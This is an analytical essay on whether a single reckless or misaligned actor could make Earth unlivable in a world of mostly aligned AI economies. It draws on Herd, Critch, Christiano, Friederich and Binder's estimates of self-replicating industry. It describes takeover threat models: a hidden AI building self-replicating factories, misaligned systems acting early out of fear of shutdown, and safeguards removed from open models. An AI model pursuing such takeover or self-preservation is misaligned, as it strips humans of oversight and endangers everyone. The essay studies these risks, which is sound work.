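# Whether One Reckless or Misaligned Actor Could Destroy a Habitable Environment That Many Aligned AI Economies Share

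## What does it mean for one actor to endanger an environment everyone shares?

Every economy on Earth depends on the same atmosphere, climate and biosphere (all the planet's living things). Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to run much of those economies, including mines, factories, power stations and the research that improves them. Much AI safety work aims to make each system do what its operator wants. If that work succeeded for nearly all AI systems, could one reckless, hostile or misaligned actor still make the planet unfit for people?

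Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a world in which many people and governments hold powerful AI systems that follow orders. The number of holders grows, and eventually one of them tells its system to hide, build self-replicating factories and take over. Herd worries about the seizure of power. Damage to air, water and living things is a narrower matter, and an actor could cause it without wanting to rule anyone. Researchers have written little on the general point. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of papers on the split between AI safety and AI ethics, found only six that connect the two fields on the theme that safe individual systems do not guarantee collective safety.

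### Aligned systems and defectors

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the relevant definition, which is that an AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano called this "intent alignment" and described its stereotypical opposite as an AI that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition concerns only motive, so a system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned system may also fail to notice a bad side effect, or build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

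This definition of intent alignment covers only the system and its operator, so a system that faithfully helps its operator poison a river is intent-aligned. The problem matters more when there are many operators, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives reasons to expect many. Whoever builds a powerful system can profit by selling copies, and rivals who see what it does have an incentive to reproduce it.

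A defector is an actor (a state, a firm, a group or an AI system) that takes a step dangerous to everyone while the others refrain. Defectors need not be villains. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), describes an "apocalyptic residual" of the few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, but it also describes powerful actors with ordinary motives who stand to gain from a destructive act, and actors who miscalculate. For example, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

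Well-meaning actors can also defect because they judge the costs and benefits differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth believes the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the world's average temperature by almost a degree.

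When the defector is itself an AI system, Critch and Krueger distinguish between developers who did not recognise how powerful it was, those who did not recognise that it was misaligned, those who lost control of its release, and those who released it knowingly. They also describe a case in which no single team is responsible, because one group's system acquires a missing ability from another group's published algorithm. Bostrom describes a harsher version of global warming in which millions of people each do a little damage. That case falls outside the present question because no single contributor could cause or prevent the disaster.

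An act does the same damage to the atmosphere whether it comes from malice or error, but the difference matters for prevention. The threat of punishment may deter a state that is weighing gains against losses, but it will not prevent a miscalculation. Intent alignment does not prevent most of these cases either. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it confers and the dangerous technologies it makes accessible, whether or not any system escapes control.

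### What people need and machines do not

The shared habitable environment consists of the temperature, air, water, light and living systems that people need and no actor can keep for itself. The physical requirements Critch and Krueger list are oxygen, liquid water, no poisons in what people breathe or drink, tolerable levels of radiation, pressure and temperature, and a supply of complex, digestible food. Machines need almost none of these, and engineers already design them to work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.

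A human industrialist who overheats the planet has to live in the heat too, which is a reason to stop. An automated industry might lack that safeguard, because it could keep running in air that people couldn't breathe.

Critch and Krueger make a stronger claim, which they call the human fragility argument. Most possible states of the Earth would kill people, so a technology able to transform the whole planet unstoppably would probably leave it unlivable unless somebody took great care to prevent that. They compare the outcome to the conditions on an arbitrarily generated planet. This comparison seems hasty, because an industry would start from the Earth as it is and change particular quantities, such as heat or the mix of gases. Whether it could change them enough to make the planet unlivable is a question of physics that Critch and Krueger do not settle. They themselves consider any particular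 route to an unlivable planet unlikely, and base their case on the number of routes.

### Dikes, walls and defenders

Economists call a good public when everyone enjoys it whether or not they helped to supply it. They long assumed that the amount available is simply the sum of what people put in. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other rules. Write *g*ᵢ for the effort of actor *i*, and *G* for the amount of the good that everyone gets:

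- Total effort: *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ
- Weakest link: *G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)
- Best shot: *G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the defence of a city to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can combine to protect a group. If the strength of the wall depends on the total labour put into it, the city's safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If the enemy comes over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on whoever built the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

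Hirshleifer's example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along a private stretch of shore. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, so higher dikes elsewhere don't help. Suppose there are two owners, building costs each of them 1, and each gains 2 if both build and nothing otherwise. If both build, each ends up 1 ahead. An owner who builds alone loses 1, and an owner who does not build gets 0. Neither can profit by shirking while the other builds, so the problem is more one of trust than of greed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in the laboratory the theory's prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

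Restraint seems to work like a dike, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest section. If each actor scores 1 for refraining from a step that would wreck the environment and 0 for taking it, everyone's safety equals the lowest score. Nineteen careful actors and one careless one therefore give 0. Varian shows that the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of a weakest-link system, so if actors differ, each newcomer could make the system less reliable. Newcomers make a system more reliable when its reliability depends on everyone's total effort.

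The dike builders' incentives apply less well to restraint. An Anarchian who leaves a gap drowns with everyone else and gains only the saved labour, whereas a defector may expect to profit from the forbidden step, or may not mind dying with everyone else. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters, which makes sense for this question. Although the outcome depends on whoever shows the least restraint, that doesn't mean people will supply restraint as readily as they supply dikes.

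Brooks raises a different objection to Anarchia, which is that a nervous owner could build a dike around all of their own land, including the side facing the neighbour. In Brooks's version, with two owners on a square island, the owner would wall three lengths instead of two and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. The equivalent for the atmosphere would be a sealed habitat with its own air, water and food. Some actors might pay to build one, but it would protect only its occupants, not the forests, the oceans or the people outside, so the objection limits the weakest-link description without overturning it. Arce and Sandler's *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) also describes softer versions of both rules, called "weaker-link" and "better-shot", in which efforts other than the lowest or the highest still count. They would count, for instance, if one actor's pollution did harm in proportion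 to its size and everyone else's restraint kept the total down.

Defence could follow the opposite rule and depend on the most capable actor. In the standard example, whoever deflects an asteroid saves everyone, including those who contributed nothing. Protection would likewise be a best-shot good if one strong coalition could find and disable a runaway factory anywhere on Earth. That coalition could then make up for any number of careless actors.

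However, a defence can also fail as a whole when any one part of it fails. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. Even if the defender has the advantage on each individual front, its payoff falls to zero when there are enough fronts, and in equilibrium it sometimes gives up without a fight. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) apply the same structure to terrorism, and quote the Irish Republican Army's message after a failed assassination that its target had to be lucky every time and the attackers only once.

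Much of the dispute about a lone defector is about which of these descriptions fits. People who expect the careful majority to cope tend to picture a best-shot defence, with most of the world's machines and intelligence on the defending side. Pessimists picture a weakest link, either in the actors' restraint or in the fronts that defenders must hold. The answer may well differ between a factory, which stays where its owner put it, and an organism that spreads after its release. It also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how the effort needed to cause a harm compares with the effort needed to prevent it.

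### The arithmetic of many chances

Let *p* be the chance that any given actor takes the dangerous step in a given year, and *n* the number of actors. Each one refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If twenty actors each have a 1% chance per year of committing a destructive act, the chance that all refrain for a year is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one act. Ten years give 200 such chances, so the chance of at least one act rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If defenders stop nine acts in ten, each actor's yearly chance of succeeding drops to 0.1% and the ten-year risk to about 18%, roughly the same as for one undefended year. To bring the ten-year risk down to 1%, defenders would have to stop about 199 acts in 200.

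| Actors, each with a 1% yearly chance | At least one act in a year | In ten years | In ten years, if defenders stop nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 39% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The 1% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real number. Bostrom and colleagues derive the same formula from a model in which nobody means any harm. Each actor estimates the value of an initiative with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor misjudges the initiative as beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, and with twenty, as in the sulphate example, it is about 97%.

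Independence is a strong assumption, because many actors may run copies of the same AI model, and a flaw in that model would affect all of them at once. If all twenty actors always erred together, the yearly chance that at least one defects would fall from 18% to 1%. But when it did happen, all twenty would defect in the same year, leaving nobody to defend the environment.

*p* is also unlikely to stay the same over time or to be the same for every actor. It would rise if the dangerous technology became cheap or if a race tempted actors to cut corners, and fall if they learned caution. Where actors differ, the most dangerous one can account for most of the risk. If *p* is zero for nineteen actors and 20% a year for the twentieth, the total risk is 20% in one year and 89% over ten. The nine-in-ten defence similarly assumes that every act is equally likely to be stopped, but a defector who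 knows which acts get through will choose one of those.

The largest uncertainty is whether *p* is above zero, since no actor can take a step that physics or engineering rules out. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can do irreversible damage to the planet, and the 1% figure holds otherwise, the ten-year probability is 43% and can never pass 50%, however many actors or years are added. Multiplying actors and years does not show whether such damage is possible, so a high result from the formula is only as good as the case for the physical mechanism behind it.

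### Irreversible damage and the loss of a habitat

The formula counts harmful acts, most of which do not permanently ruin a planet. Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilisational devastation" at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. Such an event would be the worst in recorded history, but the survivors could still rebuild. He distinguishes it from existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its future.

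Critch and Krueger call a change unstoppable when no group of humans alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if everyone agreed to try. By this demanding test, environmental damage is irreversible when the people who depend on the environment, with whatever machines they have or can build in time, cannot restore what they need before its absence kills them or the loss becomes permanent. Recovery that takes a million years does not count, because nobody can wait for it. Whether damage is irreversible also depends on what the people and machines repairing it can do. A world with a hundred capable AI economies could perhaps clean up a poisoned sea that the present world could not, though a lost species might stay lost if nobody had kept its cells or genome.

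Even reversible damage is harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note that others waste resources undoing a mistaken act, that harm may occur before anyone notices, and that actors who disagree may waste resources counteracting each other, as when one side cools the planet while the other warms it.

Loss of habitability and human extinction can also each occur without the other. Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could die out on a planet that remained livable, if people had the means to save themselves at every stage and never used them. Humanity could also survive the loss of the environment that had kept nearly everyone alive. The open air might become deadly while some thousands of people lived on in sealed habitats, dependent on machinery for breathable air.

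## Why might one defector be enough when most AI systems are aligned?

### Firms that use up what people need

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which people run out of air even though nobody attacks anyone. Technology companies start selling software that does a manager's job. Firms that adopt it negotiate and deliver faster than firms that don't, so the other firms adopt it too. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities end up trading mainly with one another, in a network Critch calls the "production web".

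The web sells goods so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case for harm, and regulators lose track of how it works. Eventually everyone can see that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then nobody can shut down the facilities, because people depend on them and they are well defended. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run low until people can no longer survive.

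Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition pushes some company to take each step, so aligning or closing one firm would not help much. In the fastest version, automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. Critch thinks competition makes such a cascade more likely, but is sure that a single agency could build one too. Only the single agency is a lone defector in the sense used here. The web has many contributors and is relevant here mainly because of the reply it drew.

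Paul Christiano gave that reply, asking why any company would behave this way if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the network of trades and invest as much as it could, but the proceeds would go to its owners. Its automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. Critch answered that boards afraid of falling behind would tell their automated executives to stop checking in. Each board would wish that the others would slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano still disagreed, arguing that a system that keeps its owners content while knowing that its actions lead to their deaths is a central example of misalignment.

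Critch's answer also depends on restraint being expensive, since otherwise careful companies could keep pace with careless ones. Christiano thought it was cheap, estimating that if people reinvest 99% of their income on average and one careful owner reinvests 95%, the owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. This may overstate the loss, because if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the owner's wealth multiplies by 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, and the owner's share falls by a little under a third.

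The researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments could intervene. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for a large share of the world's output, and their governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie, the advisers would tell national leaders that the leaders themselves were about to die, and a handful of powerful actors could agree to stop the race to the bottom. Critch still put the chance that this kind of race causes human extinction this century at 10% or more, against about 3% at most for a takeover by one actor.

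Christiano and Shulman seem to have the stronger argument about each firm's own conduct. People who own aligned machines can order them to stop, but they have no such control over a stranger's machines. Owners can fence land, guard warehouses and insure factories, but they all share one atmosphere. If ninety-nine firms stop drawing down the oxygen and the hundredth carries on, the other owners still breathe the air it is depleting. Their wealth protects them only if they use it to build sealed habitats or to coerce the firm that won't stop.

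Shulman had coercion in mind, and it could well work against a large company with a known address. But Shulman also said the balance of power might no longer protect anyone if AI lets tiny firms and countries match the superpowers in AI capability or weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers can block them. A lone defector is dangerous in exactly that case.

### Can a careful majority copy what a defector does?

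Christiano has given a more general reason to expect a careful majority to keep its share of influence. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued that the people could split into 99 groups, each able to gain influence as effectively as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99% of the total.

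The argument rests on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, people with comparable resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it. Making money is the easy case, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits to its owner.

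Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. Misalignment is the most important, but others would remain even after people had solved alignment. One is that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on, and people could not make the same threat in return. They might have a different one, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure that could prove even more vulnerable. Another is that a reckless actor, who doesn't mind whether the world survives, can use productive but risky methods that a careful actor has to forgo. A group with 1% of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, a threat that the holders of the other 99% cannot copy.

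A majority that keeps 99% of influence has lost little, but a breathable atmosphere can't be divided into shares like that. Copying the defector's strategy may even add to the environmental damage. If the defector covers land with factories as fast as possible, ninety-nine groups that do the same will keep up with its power but add ninety-nine times its waste heat and mining.

The majority could instead spend its resources on stopping the defector, which Taylor's symmetry argument does not rule out, but timing then becomes a problem. One critic of the assumption imagined two equally quick gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy whatever the other does. If the other's strategy is to shoot first, the copier learns of it too late. A defender replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, and nobody has to wait and see before using it. That is a fair logical point,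 but it means the careful side would have to act before the defector in such a contest.

### Herd's argument in five premises

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* centres on that problem of who moves first. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and in particular AGI that can make itself more capable. The argument has five premises.

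1. The first operators of AGI get systems that follow their orders. People who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. Following instructions also looks like an easier target for engineers than human values as a whole, and it lets operators correct mistakes.
2. Nobody performs a pivotal act, a decisive step that stops others from building or using dangerous AI. If progress is fairly gradual, an early system would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may lack the nerve.
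3. Systems capable of improving themselves therefore spread to more and more holders.
4. One holder orders a system to hide, build self-replicating industry, and use it to become more intelligent and develop new weapons. If a hidden factory isn't safe enough, the work can go underground or far from Earth.
5. The first holder to act without restraint probably wins.

Herd concludes that disaster follows, possibly human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

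The first three premises describe a world in which many actors hold powerful AI, and both takeover and environmental ruin could begin there. The hidden industry could also lead to either, although an actor who only wants to produce as much as possible needs to hide only if others would object. The fifth premise applies only to takeover, because the air can become unbreathable without anyone gaining control. An argument for environmental ruin must replace it with two other premises: the damage becomes irreparable before anyone stops it, and the actor who causes it either has no reason to keep the Earth habitable or fails to act on that reason.

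Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma that many players play only once. In a two-player version, each player could get 2 if both refrain and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Attacking scores higher whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), and there is no later round in which to punish it. If any attack makes the planet unlivable and both players need the planet, each gets 0 after any attack and 2 if both refrain, so neither can gain by attacking. The original numbers may still hold for a player who doesn't need the planet.

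Someone who wants to rule the Earth needs the planet intact. Herd acknowledges this in a footnote, which counts the Earth and humanity among the first attacker's near-term winnings and says that subtler methods preserve more of them. But the same footnote lists cascading nuclear launches and altered asteroid paths among the possible methods, and Herd expects attackers to use as much violence as they need. An attacker's wish to rule therefore gives the environment some protection, but that protection could disappear if the attacker were losing a war.

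Two premises need more support than the rest. One is that no one will carry out a pivotal act, and *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* gives it some support. In that paper, Critch rejects the view that an aligned team should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, calls the arguments for it flawed, and observes that successful AI laboratories don't appear to hold it. If that remains true, laboratories are unlikely to attempt a pivotal act, although a government might.

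The claim that the first unrestrained actor wins is more doubtful. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre asks what kind of fighting would make it true. Tyre imagines two AI systems commanding drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system would need to compensate. If a modest number is enough, a large and careful majority can beat a smarter attacker, but if even a vast number is too few, the majority's resources count for little. In Tyre's analysis, as Herd quotes it, a preemptive pivotal act becomes necessary if conflict settles on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this plausible because of adverse selection, meaning that attackers have reason to look for the dangerous ways to fight.

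### Which defectors have no reason to keep the Earth habitable?

Careless actors are probably the most common kind of defector. A careless owner wants what an industry produces and underestimates how much it pollutes the air, or assumes that somebody else will clean up. An AI system can be careless in much the same way. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) suggests that a misaligned system that doesn't fully understand its strategic situation might pursue a goal well short of taking over the world, or might overestimate its chances of success. Such a system could cause a disaster at a mine or chemical plant without intending to take anyone's territory.

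Omnicidal actors, who want people to die, are presumably rare, and most lack the skill to kill many. Intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its operator wants, could supply that skill unless its builders have made it refuse. For this threat, how many operators have AI matters more than their average character, because one omnicidal operator is enough.

An actor able to leave the Earth could accept the planet's ruin. Herd imagines attackers who manufacture in space and "reboot" civilisation if they can save nothing more. They would need a settlement that didn't depend on the Earth for anything, including people, food and spare parts. If the settlement still needed supplies from the Earth, its owner would have a strong interest in keeping the planet habitable.

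Herd also suggests that someone might make the Sun "go nova" and flee in the hope of claiming the rest of the reachable universe. This is speculation with no known mechanism. Known novae occur on white dwarfs that draw gas from a companion star, and the Sun is neither a white dwarf nor part of such a pair. It is also too light to end as a supernova. Estimates of what a defector could do should therefore exclude this possibility.

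AI systems that don't need a biosphere are the hardest case to judge. Such a system might still have reason to keep the planet habitable and people alive for a while, because people run the power grids, chip factories and supply chains it depends on, and because it may trade with them. Both reasons weaken as the system's own industry becomes able to repair and reproduce itself, so it could have little reason left to protect the biosphere by the time it is most able to damage it. An intent-aligned system avoids this problem only to the extent that its operator cares about the biosphere.

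Any of these systems could act early because it fears being shut down. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a self-preserving system that expects deletion does better to take a small chance of success than to accept certain defeat. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model due for replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance. Early attempts would presumably fail more often than well-prepared ones, but even a failed takeover can leave an organism loose or an industry running, so defeating the system would not necessarily save the environment.

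Nobody has measured how common these actors would be. If most people who misuse powerful AI want money or territory, then Herd's argument, even if sound, gives more reason to expect a takeover than a ruined planet. But carelessness makes a ruined planet more likely, because a careless actor could cause one without wanting to.

### If a first strike can win, why can't a pivotal act?

One reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objected that two of its premises conflict, namely that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. The reader argued that a winning attack gives the attacker the power to stop everyone else, which makes it a pivotal act, so careful actors could also use one to secure the world. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker who wins the first round can't stop others from building new AI and displacing the attacker.

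Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, bloody and dangerous. People with scruples would put it off, perhaps until it had become even bloodier, and the worst actor might perform it first. This answers the charge of contradiction by making the argument depend on who is willing to act rather than on whether the act is possible. It also makes the argument less certain, because scruples vary, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might well set them aside.

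The objection is weaker against environmental ruin. An actor attempting a pivotal act has to find and stop every dangerous project, then prevent new ones for as long as the danger lasts. Ruining the environment requires only one harmful process that nobody stops in time, and the actor responsible needn't control anybody afterwards. So even if no coalition could police AI, one actor might still be able to do irreversible damage. The objection doesn't settle whether any process could spread far and fast enough to do this.

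### Would superhuman advisers prevent it?

Another reader pointed out that every major participant would have superhuman advice. If a winner-take-all contest would obviously lead to disaster and cooperation would serve everyone better, systems built to check with their operators should tell them so before carrying out a fatal order. Shulman makes a similar point about governments.

Good advice would help most in preventing mistakes. An adviser who understood how lithium behaves in a bomb would have corrected the designers of Castle Bravo. Advice should also deter rulers who want to live. It would not deter an omnicidal operator, who would welcome a forecast of mass death, and it might inform an operator who plans to leave without deterring them.

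As a variation on the earlier arithmetic, suppose that twenty actors each have a 1% yearly chance of committing a destructive act, and that four-fifths of that chance comes from error. Advice that eliminated every error would reduce each actor's yearly chance to 0.2%. The probability of at least one act over ten years would then fall from 87% to about 33%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why even excellent advice leaves some risk that depends on the actors' motives.

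The advice might also be bad. In the discussion of Critch's stories, one participant described leaders who see AI outperform them in many fields, wrongly infer that it is as good at managing conflict, and let it make commitments that end in war. The people and AIs in this example are all trying to do what is best for their side. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and expected an AI with that much power to be reasonably good at forecasting the result. That seems likely for the most capable systems, but the mistake is more likely when a hurried operator relies on a less capable one.

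### How strongly would the world favour attack?

The third reply to Herd is that most fields don't favour attackers so heavily. The commenter who made it accepted that biotechnology comes closest to being an exception, but noted that in other fields attackers would start with far fewer resources than the defenders, who would also have powerful AI. Defenders can grow exponentially too, so if they start with 99 times the defector's industrial capacity and both sides double at the same rate, the defenders keep that lead.

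Herd argued that the worst actors would by default be the first to grow without limit, because better people would hesitate to turn even the Moon into an arms factory, let alone the Earth, or to overturn the world's political order. In the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd called this tendency for the worst actor to defect first perhaps the biggest problem in the scenario.

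Simple algebra shows what hesitation costs. If the defenders start with *R* times the defector's capacity and wait while the defector doubles *k* times, their lead shrinks to

*R* / 2ᵏ

With *R* = 99, if the defenders wait while the defector doubles its capacity three times, they are still about twelve times as strong. After seven doublings, they have only about three-quarters of the defector's capacity. The reply to Herd is therefore right if defenders notice early, but Herd is right if the defector can hide for long enough. The answer depends on growth rates and the means of detection, so a general claim that the world favours attack or defence does not settle the question.

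Greater capacity protects the environment only if the defenders can use it in time. A coalition twelve times as strong as the defector may still act too late to stop a poison or an organism from spreading. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust good systems enough to let them act, and that these systems may have limited resources. Lack of trust is a particular problem for intent-aligned systems, which could lose days waiting for cautious operators to approve a drastic response. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that attackers benefit because defenders must protect many fronts, although defensive AI might change this in particular fields.

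Herd conceded that the true balance was unknown, but judged after the discussion that none of the readers' suggestions solved the problem. Herd thought people could survive with a handful of superhuman systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely unless those systems devised some new way to coordinate. Herd also changed the second premise, because the danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk. Herd hoped they would declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely, and use the time to build an AI aligned with human values in general. In a later note in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd gives governments a similar role, since slowing the spread of AGI would help people survive if they can solve intent alignment.

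In this revised version, disaster follows only if the first holders fail to act on a danger they can see, whereas in Herd's original it follows from the normal behaviour of cautious people. The revision also leaves a lone defector with less opportunity, because fewer actors would ever hold the necessary systems.

### Aligned AI as a standing danger

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that intent-aligned AGI creates catastrophic risk even without a race to strike first. A system that always tries to do what its operators want concentrates power in their hands. Some operators may use it well for years, but power could corrupt them or successors could replace them. Friederich thinks catastrophic misuse is almost certain eventually.

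Friederich describes several forms the misuse could take. Operators might use the system as a weapon, for instance by manipulating or displacing the people who control nuclear arsenals. A dictator might use it to eliminate all internal and external challenges, or might gradually hand over the work of ruling until the system held power itself, perhaps with aims nobody had intended.

This rests on a distinction Friederich takes from Bostrom between transition risks, which arise while the world passes from one condition to another, and state risks, which last as long as a condition does. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger falls almost to zero once engineers learn how to align AGI and do so. Aligned AI is mainly a state risk, because operators can misuse it for as long as it exists. A single operator with a constant 1% yearly chance of catastrophic misuse would have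 a 63% chance of it over a century.

Much of Friederich's case concerns freedom and democracy, and it applies only partly to protecting air and water. A dictator who hopes to rule for centuries, perhaps with the help of life-extending medicine, has an unusually strong reason to look after the planet. Concentrated power also means fewer potential defectors. Friederich considers having several operators keep one another in check, but doubts that this would be stable and thinks it might make military use more likely. Each additional operator is also another actor who might damage the shared environment, so measures that protect people from a tyrant could expose them to a greater number of careless or omnicidal operators.

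Friederich suggests AGI independent enough to resist capture by any individual, which societies would develop over generations, as they did courts and universities. Unlike an intent-aligned system, it could refuse to help its operator poison a river. But people would then have to rely on the system's own goals, which may be harder to correct if they turn out wrong. The refusal would also have to survive tampering. One of Herd's readers observed that people can easily turn an openly available model that acts on good values into one that merely follows orders, with little loss of ability. As long as that remains true, a defector with a copy could remove the safeguard without anyone else's consent.

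## How fast could one self-replicating industry make the planet unlivable?

A defector with a capable, obedient AI system still needs a way to change a whole planet, and ordinary industry is one candidate. Robots could run mines, power stations and factories that build more robots, mines, power stations and factories. Nearly all the energy they use eventually becomes heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. How soon this industry could overheat the planet depends on its doubling time and on how much extra heat living things can tolerate.

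### Growth without workers

The most detailed estimate of the doubling time comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace every worker, but that industries otherwise keep their 2017 methods and nobody invents anything. At present, a country that keeps building factories soon runs out of people to staff them. If factories can also produce their own workers, growth is limited by how fast equipment can make more equipment.

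Binder calculates that speed from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables give the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. In a toy version, a single industry makes $100 of goods a year. It uses $50 of them as materials and power and $10 to replace worn machines, which leaves $40 for expansion. If producing $100 a year takes $80 of equipment, the industry can grow at a rate of 40/80, or 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, here about 1.4 years.

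For many industries at once, let *x* be the list of their yearly outputs. Three tables of numbers, *A*, *D* and *K*, give the materials, the replacements for worn equipment and the stock of equipment that each unit of output requires. If everything the industries make goes back into production and they all grow at the same rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Binder looks for the mix of industries that satisfies this equation, which is also the mix that can sustain the fastest growth. In the last century, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find such a mix. Machinery makes up 17% of output in the resulting mix, compared with about 1% in the present American economy.

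Binder then adds the factors that would slow growth, one at a time. These are the resulting doubling times in years for plants that keep their present hours, run around the clock except for maintenance, or never stop.

| Assumption added | Present hours | Round the clock | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
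| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on growth, because a $30,000 robot that does $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, pays for itself in about six weeks. Poorer ores also have little effect. Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 50% more, which lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Construction delays slow growth more, because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. The table uses average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. For comparison, Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

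Consumption slows growth more than any other factor. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

Energy is the other serious limit on growth. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would wreck the climate. Binder finds that growth falls from 0.79 a year with fossil fuels to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. These figures assume that plants run around the clock, and they exclude construction delays. Four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so the solar figure is probably too high. The later essay puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

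An economy that protects the climate and lets its citizens consume would double about every two years, while one that did neither could double about every year. Binder also doubts that restraint would last. An automated economy could start almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich, so Binder expects that someone would agree to it.

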